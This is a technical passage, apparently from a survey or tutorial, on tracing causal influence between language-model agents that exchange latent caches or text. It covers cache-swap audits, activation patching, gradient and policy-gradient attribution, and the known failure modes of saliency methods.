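On MedQA, the effect of replacing the cache depended heavily on the replacement. Zeroing the cache lowered the score by 14.7 points, while a mismatched cache lowered it by only 0.4. Cheng and colleagues used runs without a cache to divide the 14.7 points into three parts. About 3.7 points were damage from the zeros themselves, since the receiver did better with no cache than with a zeroed one. Another 10.6 points were the benefit of having any properly formed cache, and the last 0.4 were the benefit of having the right one. Part of the 10.6-point benefit came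 from better-formatted answers. Without a cache, 554 of 2,500 outputs contained no answer that the scoring program could read, compared with 34 when the receiver had the true cache.

A researcher who used only the zeroed cache might look for medical knowledge in the message to explain those 14.7 points. Testing a mismatched cache as well would prevent this mistake. The right cache could still matter for particular questions, because an average effect near zero can combine questions on which it helps with others on which it hurts.

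### Three ways to pass a cache

Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with private facts on two other systems, KVComm and C2C. KVComm passes only selected layers of the cache, here 11 of 36, whereas LatentMAS passes the whole cache. C2C (Cache-to-Cache) uses a trained adapter to connect different models, here Qwen2.5-7B as the sender and Qwen3-8B as the receiver.

With KVComm, the receiver answered 153 to 165 of 500 questions correctly with the true cache and 111 to 117 with a mismatched one. The receiver clearly used the cache's content, but the effect was only about a tenth as large as with LatentMAS, even though the researchers had selected the layers using examples of the same task, which should have helped.

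With C2C, the true cache scored 114 to 117 and the mismatched one scored 104 to 126, and which did better varied from run to run. Zeroing the cache reduced the score to between 26 and 35. The adapter's output therefore affected the receiver, but the researchers detected no benefit from using the right example. They still detected none when they rewrote the facts as a short paragraph, in case the adapter had handled the odd format poorly.

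These results cover one released version of each system on one kind of task. They don't refute the gains that C2C's developers report, most of which involve a much smaller receiver, but they do undermine an assumption of the optimistic argument. All three links pass continuous numbers, so a gradient could exist across any of them. Yet in the C2C test, explaining the receiver's answer by the facts the sender had read would have been a mistake.

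### Information sent and information used

A message can contain information that the receiver does not use. A simple classifier might be able to extract the tenant's name from the reader's cache, while the answerer would reply "thirty" whatever the name was. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, take the distinction between sent and used information from 2019 work by Lowe and colleagues on agents that learn to communicate. Information is sent if the message varies with the sender's information, and used if the receiver's behaviour varies with the message. Zhang and Emu report that the 2019 work showed common measures could register communication even when the message had no effect on the receiver.

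Zhang and Emu propose a different test for each. For information sent, they ask whether one can predict from the message that the sender's own answer is correct. For information used, they replace the message and observe the receiver. They tested LatentMAS in July 2026, shortly before the larger audit, and split the effect of adding a message into two parts:

(right message − no message) = (wrong message − no message) + (right message − wrong message)

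Here a wrong message is one that the sender produced for another question of similar length. The first term on the right-hand side measures how any message of this kind affects accuracy, and the second measures the value of the correct content.

For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, a wrong message lowered accuracy by 6.17 points and the right content recovered 5.17, so adding the message lowered accuracy by only 1.00 point overall. For Qwen3-8B, a wrong message raised accuracy by 3.96 points and the right content lowered it by 2.29, for an overall gain of 1.67. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-4B gained 15.00 points, of which 8.33 remained with a wrong message and 6.67 depended on the right one. Qwen3-8B gained 10.00 points, of which 8.12 remained with a wrong message and 1.88 depended on the right one.

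The samples are small. The MATH-500 result for Qwen3-4B comes from a single run on 60 problems, so the 6.67-point difference amounts to four problems, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.42 to 12.50 points. The Qwen3-8B result comes from only 40 problems. On GSM8K, Zhang and Emu ran Qwen3-4B three times on 100 questions and found that the right content added 5.17 points, while Cheng and colleagues ran five times on 500 questions and found that it added 1.5. The set-ups differed, but I expect the larger sample to give the better estimate of the effect's size. The decomposition is useful even if the exact figures are wrong, because two opposite effects can add up to a total near zero.

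The receiver may also be able to produce the right content itself. To test this, Zhang and Emu had the receiver generate its own latent message with the same amount of computation. On GSM8K with Qwen3-4B, the receiver scored 2.00 points lower with the sender's message than with its own, a difference too small to be reliable. The sender's message worked better than one meant for another question, but there was no evidence that a second agent had contributed anything.

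A stronger test of whether a receiver uses a message is to change one fact and predict the new answer. Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues did this in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), using models that repeatedly revise a whole draft instead of writing from left to right. One agent was told which of ten codes the pair needed, and the other had the table of codes. They exchanged messages of four vectors, with 128 numbers in each. When the researchers changed an entry in the table, the first agent gave the new code every time. The researchers could predict this without translating the vectors into words.

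The developers trained the link to preserve this kind of information, so other latent links may respond less predictably. The experiment also shows that the timing of a patch matters. The first message requested a code, the second supplied it, and a single exchange at the end succeeded only 10.8 per cent of the time. A researcher who replaced only the final message would learn which code it carried, but nothing about the request that determined it.

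In another task, Gazzaev and colleagues gave each agent one of the two scientific facts needed to answer a question. The receiver was right 80.8 per cent of the time with the proper messages, 46.8 per cent with mismatched ones and 72.6 per cent with none. The 34.0-point difference between proper and mismatched messages shows that the receiver used their content, but it overstates how much the messages helped, since accuracy was only 8.2 points higher with the proper messages than with none.

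All these experiments replace whole messages. To find the important parts of one, Zhang and Emu propose component restoration. They start with a wrong message, put back one component C of the right message, such as the keys at one layer for a stretch of tokens, and calculate

restored share = (s_C − s_wrong) / (s_right − s_wrong)

where s is a score for the correct answer. A result near 1 means that this component restores almost the whole effect, and a result near 0 means that it restores almost none. This is the same calculation as the 75 per cent in the lease example. It requires the right and wrong messages to produce clearly different scores, or the denominator is close to zero. As a check, restoring the entire message must give exactly 1.

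Zhang and Emu define this measure but report no results from it. The larger audit gives only a hint about where the content lies. Cheng and colleagues tested a LatentMAS mode that discards the cache entries for the sender's input and keeps only the sender's latest latent steps. Accuracy on the private facts fell to about 3.5 per cent with both the true and mismatched caches. Perhaps the receiver had been getting the facts from the discarded entries, and the latent steps had carried little. But only about 19 per cent of the outputs contained a readable answer, so the change may simply have disrupted the receiver.

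### When agents duplicate each other

Patching one part at a time can miss agents that do the same job. Suppose two readers each send the notice period to the answerer. Let a be 1 if the first reader's message contains the right period and 0 if it doesn't, let b be the same for the second reader, and let the correctness of the answer be

y = min(1, a + b)

With a = b = 1, the answer is right. If we replace the first reader's message with one that lacks the period, y stays at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1. The same happens if we replace only the second reader's message. If we replace both, y falls to 0. Patching one reader at a time would therefore give both a score of zero, although the answer depends entirely on their messages.

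Cheng and colleagues created a real case of this when they gave Qwen3-8B the private facts twice, once in the cache and once as text in its prompt. The model answered all 500 questions correctly with both sources or with either one alone. With neither, it got 117 to 126 right. Anyone who had tested the cache only while the text was present would have concluded that the cache carried no information.

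Restoring parts instead of removing them has the opposite fault. If neither message contains the period, y is 0, and restoring either one raises it to 1. Each reader then gets full credit, and the credits add up to 2 for an answer worth 1. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues show how the two tests are related:

effect of removal = effect of restoration + interaction

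The interaction measures how much a part's effect depends on the state of everything else. For either reader, the equation is 0 = 1 + (−1). If the answer needed both messages, restoring only one would have no effect and removing one would ruin the answer, so the equation would be 1 = 0 + 1.

They measured these terms for the attention heads of GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". One head had the largest restoration effect, 2.58, but an interaction of −2.28, so removing it had an effect of only 0.29, the twelfth largest. Ranking by restoration missed heads that detect the repeated name, because their output matters only when other heads are there to use it.

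The effects of removing individual heads also don't add up to the effect of removing them as a group. Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the 26 heads that earlier research had identified as responsible for the task, and the score for the right name relative to the wrong one fell by 4.75. When they removed all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68, because the other heads pushed the model towards the wrong name once the 26 were gone.

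The interaction tends to shrink as the two inputs become more alike. This is a reason to change one word of the lease rather than swap in another tenant's message, but an input that is too similar can hide part of the mechanism. When the researchers only exchanged the names in the GPT-2 sentences, removal and restoration ranked the heads almost identically, but both missed heads that a larger change revealed.

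Another kind of redundancy occurs when a backup acts only after the main part fails. For example, a critic might speak only when the planner leaves out a step. If we remove the step from the planner's message, the critic supplies it, and the planner seems unimportant. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) handle such cases by pinning, or holding later parts at their original values while patching an earlier one. In our example, keeping the critic silent would reveal the planner's contribution. In GPT-2, pinning raised the primary heads' score from 0.14 to 1.16 and lowered the backup heads' score from 0.74 to 0.60. Pinning does not help with two readers that both always send the notice period, since the second message would still be enough. We have to replace both at once.

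With four agents, testing every combination of whole messages takes only sixteen runs. Inside the models there are far too many combinations to test, so JuntaLearner, the method in *Slaying the Hydra*, uses gradients to learn which groups of parts are worth replacing together. It still performs the replacements, and the compute it needs does not increase with the number of candidates. A search of this kind across agents would need gradients to pass between them, which favours differentiable collectives. So far, however, the researchers have tested the method only on attention heads in single models of up to eight billion parameters.

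### Counting the reruns

Exact patching is slow, even one place at a time, because each replacement needs its own run. Four agents with 36 layers each, as in Qwen3-8B, and 500 token positions per agent give 4 × 36 × 500 = 72,000 places to patch. At two seconds per run, testing them all would take 40 hours to explain one answer using one altered input. Testing every pair of places would take about 2.6 billion runs.

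Some of this work is avoidable. A replacement in the last agent doesn't require the earlier agents to run again. In the reader, the entries for tokens before the changed word are the same in both runs, so they don't need patching. A researcher could also begin with blocks of six layers and fifty positions, which reduces the count to 240, and then look more closely at the blocks that matter. But this search can miss an important block if another block duplicates it or its own parts cancel out. If the agents sample their words, each measurement also needs several repetitions.

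Attribution patching avoids most of the reruns by using gradients to estimate all 72,000 effects at once. This does require the links between the agents to be differentiable.

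## Gradient attribution across agents

Attribution patching estimates each effect from a slope. Let a be one number in the clean run, a′ its counterpart in the altered run, and y the output score, such as the score for "sixty" minus the score for "thirty". The estimate is

effect of replacing a with a′ ≈ (a′ − a)·∂y/∂a

For an activation made of many numbers, we add up these products. The software runs the agents once on each lease, then computes all the derivatives in one backward pass through the clean run. The estimate is exact if y changes linearly with a, and approximate otherwise.

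Other gradient scores use the same derivative, but they multiply it by something else or measure it at different points.

### The chain rule through two agents

Consider two very simple agents. The sender turns a number x into the message m = 2x, and the receiver turns the message into the output y = m². At x = 1, the message is 2 and the output is 4. The chain rule gives

dy/dx = (dy/dm)·(dm/dx) = 2m · 2 = 4 · 2 = 8

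The software works backwards, finding the receiver's 4 first and then multiplying it by the sender's 2. Between language models, the 4 becomes a list with one entry for each number in the message. The sender needs only this list to finish the calculation, so two companies could compute the attribution together without showing each other their models' weights.

From this derivative we can compute three scores for x:

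- The plain gradient is dy/dx, which is 8.
- Gradient times input is x·dy/dx, which is also 8, because x is 1.
- Integrated gradients average the slope between a baseline x₀ and x, then multiply the average by the distance between them: (x − x₀)·∫₀¹ y′(x₀ + α(x − x₀)) dα. With a baseline of 0, the slope at each point is 8α, which averages 4, so the score is 4.

The plain gradient predicts small changes well. If x rises by 0.01, y rises by about 0.08. Gradient times input applies the slope at x = 1 all the way down to 0, so it predicts that removing x would lower the output by 8, although the output is only 4. Integrated gradients give the true drop. When there are several inputs, their integrated gradients add up to the difference between the output and its value at the baseline.

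In practice, the software averages the slope at a limited number of points. Ten points from 0.1 to 1 give 4.4 in this example instead of 4, and each point requires another forward and backward pass through both agents. For the lease, the software computes one score per token by adding up the products for all the numbers in the token's embedding. The baseline could be a blank text or the lease with the other notice period.

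The scores that integrated gradients give to the parts of a message depend on the path taken from the baseline to the actual message. Suppose the sender produces two numbers, m₁ = x and m₂ = x², and the receiver multiplies them. At x = 1 the output is 1. If we move both numbers from 0 to 1 in a straight line, each gets a score of 1/2. If we instead raise x from 0 to 1 and use the messages the sender produces along the way, m₁ gets 1/3 and m₂ gets 2/3. Both pairs add up to 1, so we can't tell from the total which is right. I prefer the second pair for explaining a joined system because it uses only messages that the sender can send, but it requires running the sender again at every point on the path.

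No published experiment seems to have propagated attribution scores through a latent link between language models and then checked them by intervention. The most developed work on gradient attribution between agents keeps the messages in text.

### Gradients inside agents that exchange text

Yang and colleagues presented Gradient-Based Connections (GBC) in 2026 at SIGDIAL, a conference on dialogue systems. GBC's gradients are actual derivatives, whereas some other systems, such as TextGrad, use "gradient" to mean written criticism that one model passes back to another.

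GBC starts after the agents have finished, when all their messages are fixed. Suppose agent v wrote a reply after reading a text from agent u. Write P for the probability that v's model gives to the whole reply, which is the product of the probabilities of its words. Write Eₜⱼ for number j in the embedding of token t in u's text, and Gₜⱼ for the derivative of P with respect to Eₜⱼ. Yang and colleagues reduce the table of derivatives to one weight for the connection from u to v, and they tried four ways of doing so:

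- mean of L1 norm, the average over tokens of Σⱼ |Gₜⱼ|;
- maximum of L1 norm, the largest Σⱼ |Gₜⱼ| of any token;
- mean product with input, the average over tokens of Σⱼ GₜⱼEₜⱼ;
- maximum product with input, the largest Σⱼ GₜⱼEₜⱼ of any token.

The L1 norm measures sensitivity but not its direction. The product, gradient times input, can be negative, so a text that made the reply much less likely would get a low weight.

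For each reply, GBC by default keeps only the predecessor with the largest weight. The formula used to compute the weights can change which predecessor it keeps. Suppose the answerer receives messages from the reader and from a statute agent, which looks up statutes. The reader's message has three tokens with L1 norms of 1, 1 and 10, and the statute agent's message has two tokens with norms of 5 each. The averages are 4 and 5, so the mean selects the statute agent. The maxima are 10 and 5, so the maximum selects the reader. If a reply has only one predecessor, GBC keeps it whatever its weight.

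GBC starts its backward walk at what Yang and colleagues call a verbal loss, a written comparison of the system's output with the correct one. It then moves to the final reply, to that reply's strongest predecessor, and so on until it reaches the original input. The resulting trajectory is a chain of texts that runs from the original input to the verbal loss. GBC uses the weights only to choose the path and does not multiply them along it.

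A language model, GPT-4, then reads the trajectories together with the agents' prompts, their tools and the results of earlier rounds. It picks the agents whose prompts need work and rewrites them, usually by adding warnings with a failure from the trajectories as an example. Its instructions include a warning that some trajectories have noisy causality and should be disregarded. The gradients select the trajectories GPT-4 reads, but GPT-4 has to judge which agent made the mistake, because the gradients measure what made a reply more or less likely, not whether it was correct.

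Joining the connections in this way loses information that the chain rule would keep. Suppose a manager tells the reader to be polite, and the reader writes, "Dear colleague, the notice period is thirty days." The instruction strongly affects the greeting, and the number strongly affects the answerer. Both connections get large weights, so GBC could draw a path from the manager's instruction to the answer, although the instruction didn't affect it. With a continuous message in two parts, the manager's effects on the parts might be 10 and 0, and the parts' effects on the answer 0 and 10. The chain rule correctly gives a total effect of 10·0 + 0·10 = 0. This is an advantage of a differentiable link, at least for small changes.

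### What the prompt updates achieved

Yang and colleagues tested GBC on two benchmarks. In MultiWOZ, a system helps users with hotels, restaurants, trains, taxis and attractions. A manager agent assigns each request to a worker for its domain, and a responder writes the reply. Joint goal accuracy is the share of turns in which the system has correctly recorded everything the user wants, and Success is the share of dialogues in which it provides all the information requested. In the retail part of τ-bench, agents use tools to serve a simulated customer, and a task counts as solved only if both the actions and the replies are right.

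The agents went through ten rounds of prompt updates on each benchmark, using 30 training dialogues for MultiWOZ and 10 training tasks for τ-bench. For MultiWOZ, this took 8 to 9.5 hours with Qwen-3-32B on four GPUs. Those runs saved memory by not storing gradients for the agents' fixed prompts. The table shows the results as percentages.

| System | Qwen: joint goal accuracy | Qwen: Success | Qwen: τ-bench | Llama: joint goal accuracy | Llama: Success | Llama: τ-bench |
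|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 44.4 | 40 | 22.6 | 40.3 | 71 | 7.0 |
| Several agents, original prompts | 28.9 | 80 | 13.0 | 24.3 | 57 | 6.1 |
| GBC, mean L1 | 54.4 | 94 | 13.9 | 28.6 | 7 | 8.7 |
| GBC, maximum L1 | 53.0 | 95 | 24.3 | 36.7 | 54 | 9.6 |
| GBC, mean product | 51.9 | 83 | 24.3 | 39.0 | 59 | 8.7 |
| GBC, maximum product | 51.0 | 86 | 17.4 | 38.9 | 62 | 9.6 |

Llama here is Llama-3.3-70B. For Qwen-3-32B, the improvement on MultiWOZ is large under all four formulas, and joint goal accuracy ends well above the single agent's. The lead over the single agent on τ-bench is much smaller. The percentages are consistent with a set of 115 tasks, in which case the difference between 24.3% and 22.6% would be two tasks. The best results on the two benchmarks also come from different formulas. Mean L1, which did best on MultiWOZ's joint goal accuracy, added less than one point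 on τ-bench.

With Llama, the multi-agent system never reached the single agent's joint goal accuracy. Under mean L1, its Success fell from 57% of dialogues to 7%, even though its joint goal accuracy rose by 4.3 points. The new prompts apparently made the agents more careful about recording what the user wanted but almost unable to complete requests.

### Does better attribution go with better results?

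Yang and colleagues report that better attribution is associated with more effective optimization. They checked whether each trajectory contained the worker responsible for the dialogue's domain. The two L1 formulas scored highest on this test for both models, and the researchers present this as the reason these formulas also led to the best MultiWOZ results.

The claim holds for Qwen, where both L1 formulas beat both product formulas on joint goal accuracy and on Success. It fails for Llama, where the ordering is reversed on both measures. In joint goal accuracy, for example, Llama reached 28.6 and 36.7 with the L1 formulas and 39.0 and 38.9 with the product formulas. The paper gives a single score for each condition, with no range over repeated runs, so we can't tell how much of either ordering is due to chance.

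The accuracy test is weak. In a conversation about a hotel, a trajectory passes if it contains the hotel worker, even if that worker did its job and the responder garbled the result. A rule that always inserted the worker for the dialogue's domain would score perfectly without computing any gradient. The test could also fail a correct attribution. Errors across domains were among the most frequent in these experiments, and if the manager sends a hotel request to the restaurant worker, the trajectory that explains the error may not include the hotel worker.

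A better experiment would trace trajectories through randomly chosen predecessors, give them to GPT-4, and keep everything else the same. Neither the main results nor the appendices include this control. Since GPT-4 sees the correct answers as well as the failures, it might write useful warnings from almost any trajectory. The whole procedure produced the gain from 28.9 to 54.4, but how much of it came from the gradients is unknown.

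Other work suggests that agents' prompts can improve without gradients. *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Prompt Optimization* (2026) uses evaluations of finished runs to assign credit to rounds and roles, then updates the prompts of the weakest components. It reports reliable gains across benchmarks and model families. In *CANTANTE* (2026), a language model compares several runs of the same query with different agent settings and gives each agent a credit between −1 and +1. Better performance is poor evidence that a score has found the cause of an error, though neither result shows that GBC's gradients are useless.

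### Averages over sampled text

GBC's derivatives hold every written word fixed. A researcher who wants to know how an activation affects the choice of words, and through them the outcome, can use a policy gradient, the estimator that reinforcement learning uses to train models on text they sample. Let h be an activation in the reader, R the reward for a complete run, and b a reference value such as the average reward. The derivative of the average reward is

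∂E[R]/∂h = E[(R − b)·Σₜ ∂ log π(wₜ)/∂h]

where π(wₜ) is the probability the reader gave to word t. If a run goes better than average, the formula credits changes that would make its words more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same estimator for training, with the model's weights in place of h, and points out that a single reward for a long text leaves it unclear which words earned it.

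No derivative in this formula passes through the answerer, so the reader's words could go to a model behind a company's interface, a search engine or the tenant, as long as someone scores the final result. The method can therefore work across the breaks that stop an ordinary gradient. However, the reader must sample its words, because a reader that always picks the most likely one produces no alternatives to compare.

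Gradient estimates from single runs are noisy. In the earlier example, the reader writes "thirty" with probability p, and the chance of a wrong answer is 0.05 + 0.9p. Let R be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, and let z be the raw score of "thirty" minus that of "sixty". The true derivative of the average of R with respect to z is 0.9·p(1 − p), or about 0.22 at p = 0.52. With b = 0, single-run estimates have a standard deviation of 0.26, so reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 700 runs. Setting b to the average reward reduces this to about 120.

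That many runs are enough when z influences only one word. Suppose z also influences, with equal strength, a hundred fifty-fifty choices of phrasing that don't affect the answer. These choices leave the true derivative unchanged, but each adds noise to the sum, so the same precision now takes more than 60,000 runs. Long messages and long reasoning make this worse, unless the researcher can tell in advance which words to leave out.

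In *From Outcome to Representation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined policy gradients with integrated gradients and tested the combination on single models that reason in text. Their method, Integrated Policy Gradient, scales an internal component from zero to its actual value and computes the policy gradient with respect to that component at ten points along the way, using groups of three or five sampled solutions. It then averages the scores over many questions to find the components that matter most for reaching a correct answer.

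In principle, the scores add up to the difference between the average reward with the components intact and the average reward with all of them at the baseline. The proof assumes that solutions are sampled from the partly scaled model at every point, so the sum need not match if the software reuses solutions from the unaltered model. The version used in the experiments also divides rewards by their spread within each group, so its scores are useful for ranking components but aren't shares of the accuracy.

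Li and colleagues included the random control that GBC lacks. Setting the top-ranked features to zero lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.0 to 28.8 per cent, while setting random features to zero lowered it only to 59.8. On a set of non-reasoning tasks, the top-ranked features mattered no more than random ones. This is good evidence that the method found features the model depends on for mathematics.

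Amplifying the selected neurons had smaller effects. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it raised accuracy on GSM8K from 82.4 to 84.6 per cent, compared with 82.9 for random neurons. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 10 to 20 per cent, but that is only three more problems out of thirty, and amplifying the most active neurons did equally well.

Li and colleagues also compared Integrated Policy Gradient with ordinary integrated gradients that held the sampled words fixed. They built a reference set by switching off random groups of neurons and keeping the groups whose removal did the most damage. About 30 per cent of the neurons that Integrated Policy Gradient ranked highest were in this set, compared with 9 per cent for ordinary integrated gradients and 6 per cent for a random choice. Integrated Policy Gradient still missed most of the reference set. The influence that passes through sampled words seems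 to matter, but the two methods also scored different targets. Integrated Policy Gradient used the reward, while ordinary integrated gradients used the probability of the answer's tokens.

The noise appeared in these experiments too. Li and colleagues write that estimates from ten or fewer questions had high variance and that the signal became more reliable with twenty or more, although amplification reached 83.17 per cent accuracy with both ten and twenty questions. They also applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter model, but not to a group of agents.

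The same estimator could extend circuit discovery to sampled reasoning. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that preserves a behaviour when everything else is switched off. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to find the important connections. Edge attribution patching applies attribution patching to connections, and a variant called EAP-IG uses integrated gradients for a more reliable estimate. To apply this to sampled text, one could give each connection j a dial zⱼ and let it carry

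zⱼ·(clean value) + (1 − zⱼ)·(altered value)

The model would write many solutions at each of several dial settings, and the policy gradient would estimate how the average loss changes with each dial zⱼ. If the loss also depends directly on the dials, for example because it compares the altered model's probabilities with the original's, the derivative needs a second term. With several agents, the connections could include those inside every agent whose weights the researcher has.

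No published work seems to have tested this version for connections. Sampling afresh at each setting takes compute, and the estimates may be too noisy to use because a small change to an early word can send the rest of a long solution in another direction. It might be more accurate to run the agents many times with a connection intact and many times with it altered, then compare the averages. But each connection would need its own set of runs.

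### Explaining one sampled answer

Policy gradients describe averages, so to explain why the answerer told this tenant "thirty", we can instead resample from a point in that run. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) does this for steps in a single model's written reasoning. It generates many completions from just before a step and many from just after it, and takes the difference in average reward as the step's importance.

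In the lease example, the answerer is right 48.2 per cent of the time if we resume just before the reader picks a number, and 5 per cent if we resume just after it writes "thirty", so that word lowers the chance of a correct answer by 43.2 points. We can then use an ordinary gradient inside the reader to score each token of the lease by its effect on the probability of "thirty". Both steps work when the agents communicate in plain text.

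Resampling is slow. With a hundred completions at each word, a hundred-word message takes about 10,000 completions, while a continuous link needs one backward pass to score every part of the message. But resampling measures the effect of actually writing each word.

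## Where gradient scores mislead

A gradient score takes little compute because it estimates a change's effect from the slope at one point, without making the change. Researchers found errors in these estimates first in image classifiers and later in language models. Their measurements all come from single models rather than groups of agents, and later work has disputed or fixed some of the failures.

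### Maps that survive a random network

A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by its score, to show which parts of the picture a classifier relied on. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the classifier at all. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, from the output layer downwards, and recomputed the maps at each stage. A network with random weights can't recognize a bird, so a map that explains how the trained network recognized one should change when the weights are randomized.

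The plain gradient passed this test, but Guided Backpropagation failed it. Guided Backpropagation sets negative gradient entries to zero as they pass back through the network's ReLUs (units that output zero for negative inputs), which makes the maps look cleaner. The maps did not change, no matter how many layers were random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines without a network.

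With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the bird was still visible in the maps after several blocks of layers had become random, because both methods multiply the slope by the input and so copy the picture's structure into the map. But the signs of the scores lost their relation to the original almost as soon as the top layers were random, which someone judging the maps by eye could easily have missed.

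In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied that the choice of images had influenced the result. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so even a random network may give a map that highlights the digit. They built tasks where they knew the right map in advance. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso when the network was trained, and both photographs when it was random.

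Yona and Greenfeld agree that a method that ignores the model is useless for explaining it, but they argue that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) partly supports this. On images, every tested method that leaves gradients unmodified responded to random weights, so passing the test is little help in choosing among them.

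Nobody seems to have published this test for agents joined by latent messages, though it would be easy to run. A researcher would randomize the reader's weights, leave the answerer's unchanged and recompute the scores for the lease. The lease should contain several time periods, such as the length of the tenancy and the deadline for repairs. If the notice period were the only number in it, a method could highlight the right words just because they contain a number.

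### Baselines, shifts and manipulation

Gradient times input and integrated gradients depend on where the input's zero is set. The two simple agents double x and then square the result, so x = 1 gives 4. If the input is instead recorded as u = x + 3, and the first agent subtracts 3 before doubling, the system computes the same outputs, but its input is 4 instead of 1. The slope is still 8, so gradient times input rises from 8 to 32. Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 change from 4 to −32, because u = 0 means x = −3, where the output is 36.

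Moving the baseline along with the input fixes this. With the baseline at u = 3, the integrated-gradients score is 4 again. In an image, zero at least means a black pixel, but zero has no such natural meaning in a hidden state, because an adapter could add a constant that the receiver then removes. The baseline for a latent link therefore needs to be a meaningful message, such as the one for the same lease with a different notice period.

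Integrated gradients could depend heavily on the choice of baseline. In the audit of LatentMAS, zeroing the cache lowered the MedQA score far more than using a mismatched cache did. Integrated gradients computed from a zeroed cache would therefore probably divide up an effect that has little to do with the question.

People can also distort explanations on purpose. Adebayo and colleagues cite attacks on saliency methods by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Kindermans and colleagues. We can see how such an attack might work between agents in the example where the sender produces m₁ = x and m₂ = x². The original receiver computes y = m₁m₂. A developer who wants to hide its use of m₁ could change it to

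y = m₁m₂ + ½(m₂ − m₁²)

For every message the sender can produce, m₂ equals m₁², so the added term is zero and the outputs stay the same. But at x = 1, the gradient for m₁ falls from 1 to 0, and the gradient for m₂ rises from 1 to 1.5. The gradient for x remains 3 because the extra term affects only combinations of m₁ and m₂ that the sender never sends. Replacing the whole message with another that the sender can produce also gives the same result for both receivers.

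Gradient scores can mislead without anyone intending it. A latent message contains thousands of numbers, and real messages may occupy a small part of the space of possible values. Training adjusts the receiver only on the messages it gets, so slopes in other directions are largely unconstrained. Measuring the slope along a change the sender could make, such as the difference between the messages for two leases, is safer than scoring each number separately.

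### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Integrated gradients are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the output and its baseline value. They are also linear, so if we add two models together, each score for the combined model is the sum of the scores for the two models. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that any method with both properties can fail to improve on random guessing when people use it to infer how a model behaves.

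To see why, consider two receivers with a single input m. Both output 0 at m = 0 and 1 at m = 1, but one computes y = m, while the other computes y = 3m up to m = 0.5 and y = 2 − m after that. A complete method has to give m a score of 1 in both. But at m = 1, raising m raises the first output and lowers the second, so we can't tell from the score which will happen. With many inputs, the theorem also uses linearity.

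The result holds only under two further conditions. First, the class of possible models must be moderately rich, so that models with the same behaviour near an input can differ elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Second, the question must be about the model's behaviour near the input, and the baseline must lie further away. If the baseline in the example were m = 0.9, the scores would be 0.1 and −0.1, which have the right signs.

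The theorem shows that the method can fail, but not how often. A particular network might behave so regularly that integrated gradients usually give the right answer. The theorem also doesn't cover the plain gradient, which is linear but not complete. For a small enough change, a nonzero slope gives the correct direction by definition, but the slope alone doesn't determine how small the change must be.

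Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the exact question first. Running the model repeatedly can then answer it better than a complex attribution method. For example, someone who wants to know whether a longer notice period would change the answer can edit the lease and run the model again. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) instead changes the attribution method, rejecting completeness as too restrictive and keeping only linearity. The new method starts with functions simple enough to explain with confidence, then combines their explanations to explain the full model.

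In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train the scores on the task itself. Their method blends each component's own value with its value from an altered run. Each training step randomly sets how many components mostly keep their own values, and gradient descent adjusts the scores so that the top-ranked components preserve the behaviour however many are kept. The method learns a ranking, which doesn't change when a constant is added to every score, so completeness doesn't constrain it. One training step gives, on average, a version of integrated gradients, and further steps correct the result against the behaviour the researcher wants to explain.

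The method leads the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public comparison of ways to find important components, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. Arora and colleagues acknowledge a problem with this measure. It has no upper limit, so a selection of components can score far above 1 by favouring the right answer more strongly than the whole model does. The method also did well on a second measure, which counts only whether the model still favours the right answer. Because the method trains by gradient descent, it would need gradients between agents to rank their components together. So far, it has been tested only on single models, and the ranking it learns applies to a set of examples rather than to one answer.

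*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking decides the order of every pair. Suppose two readers always send the same notice period and we train the answerer twice. One version may rely on the first reader and the other on the second, with equal accuracy. A faithful ranking would then have to change between versions, so it could not be stable. Ranking the readers as tied is the only way to keep both properties, but it gives up completeness. We can still explain a single trained system, but the explanation may not hold after retraining.

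### Saturation

Redundant messages also make gradient scores misleading within one system. In the patching example with two readers, y = min(1, a + b). At a = b = 1, the sum is 2, and a slight change to either message leaves it above 1. So y doesn't change and both gradients are 0, the same scores that patching one reader at a time gave.

Integrated gradients do better here. From a baseline of 0, both inputs rise together from 0 to 1, so at a fraction α of the way the sum is 2α. Until α reaches 0.5, y has a slope of 1 with respect to each input. After that, both slopes are 0. Each reader therefore gets

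(1 − 0)·(0.5·1 + 0.5·0) = 0.5

and the scores add up to the actual output of 1. But this works only because the baseline removes both messages. If it removes the first reader's message and keeps the second, the sum never falls below 1 and the first reader scores 0 again.

Probabilities also saturate. Suppose the answerer gives "thirty" a probability of 99.9 per cent, but would give "thirty" and "sixty" 50 per cent each without the reader's message. The message raises the difference between their raw scores from 0 to 6.9. The slope of the probability at 99.9 per cent is 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001, so the gradient predicts that removing the message would lower the probability by 0.7 percentage points. The true drop is 49.9 points. Measuring raw scores instead of probabilities avoids this problem, which is one reason researchers usually use score differences when patching.

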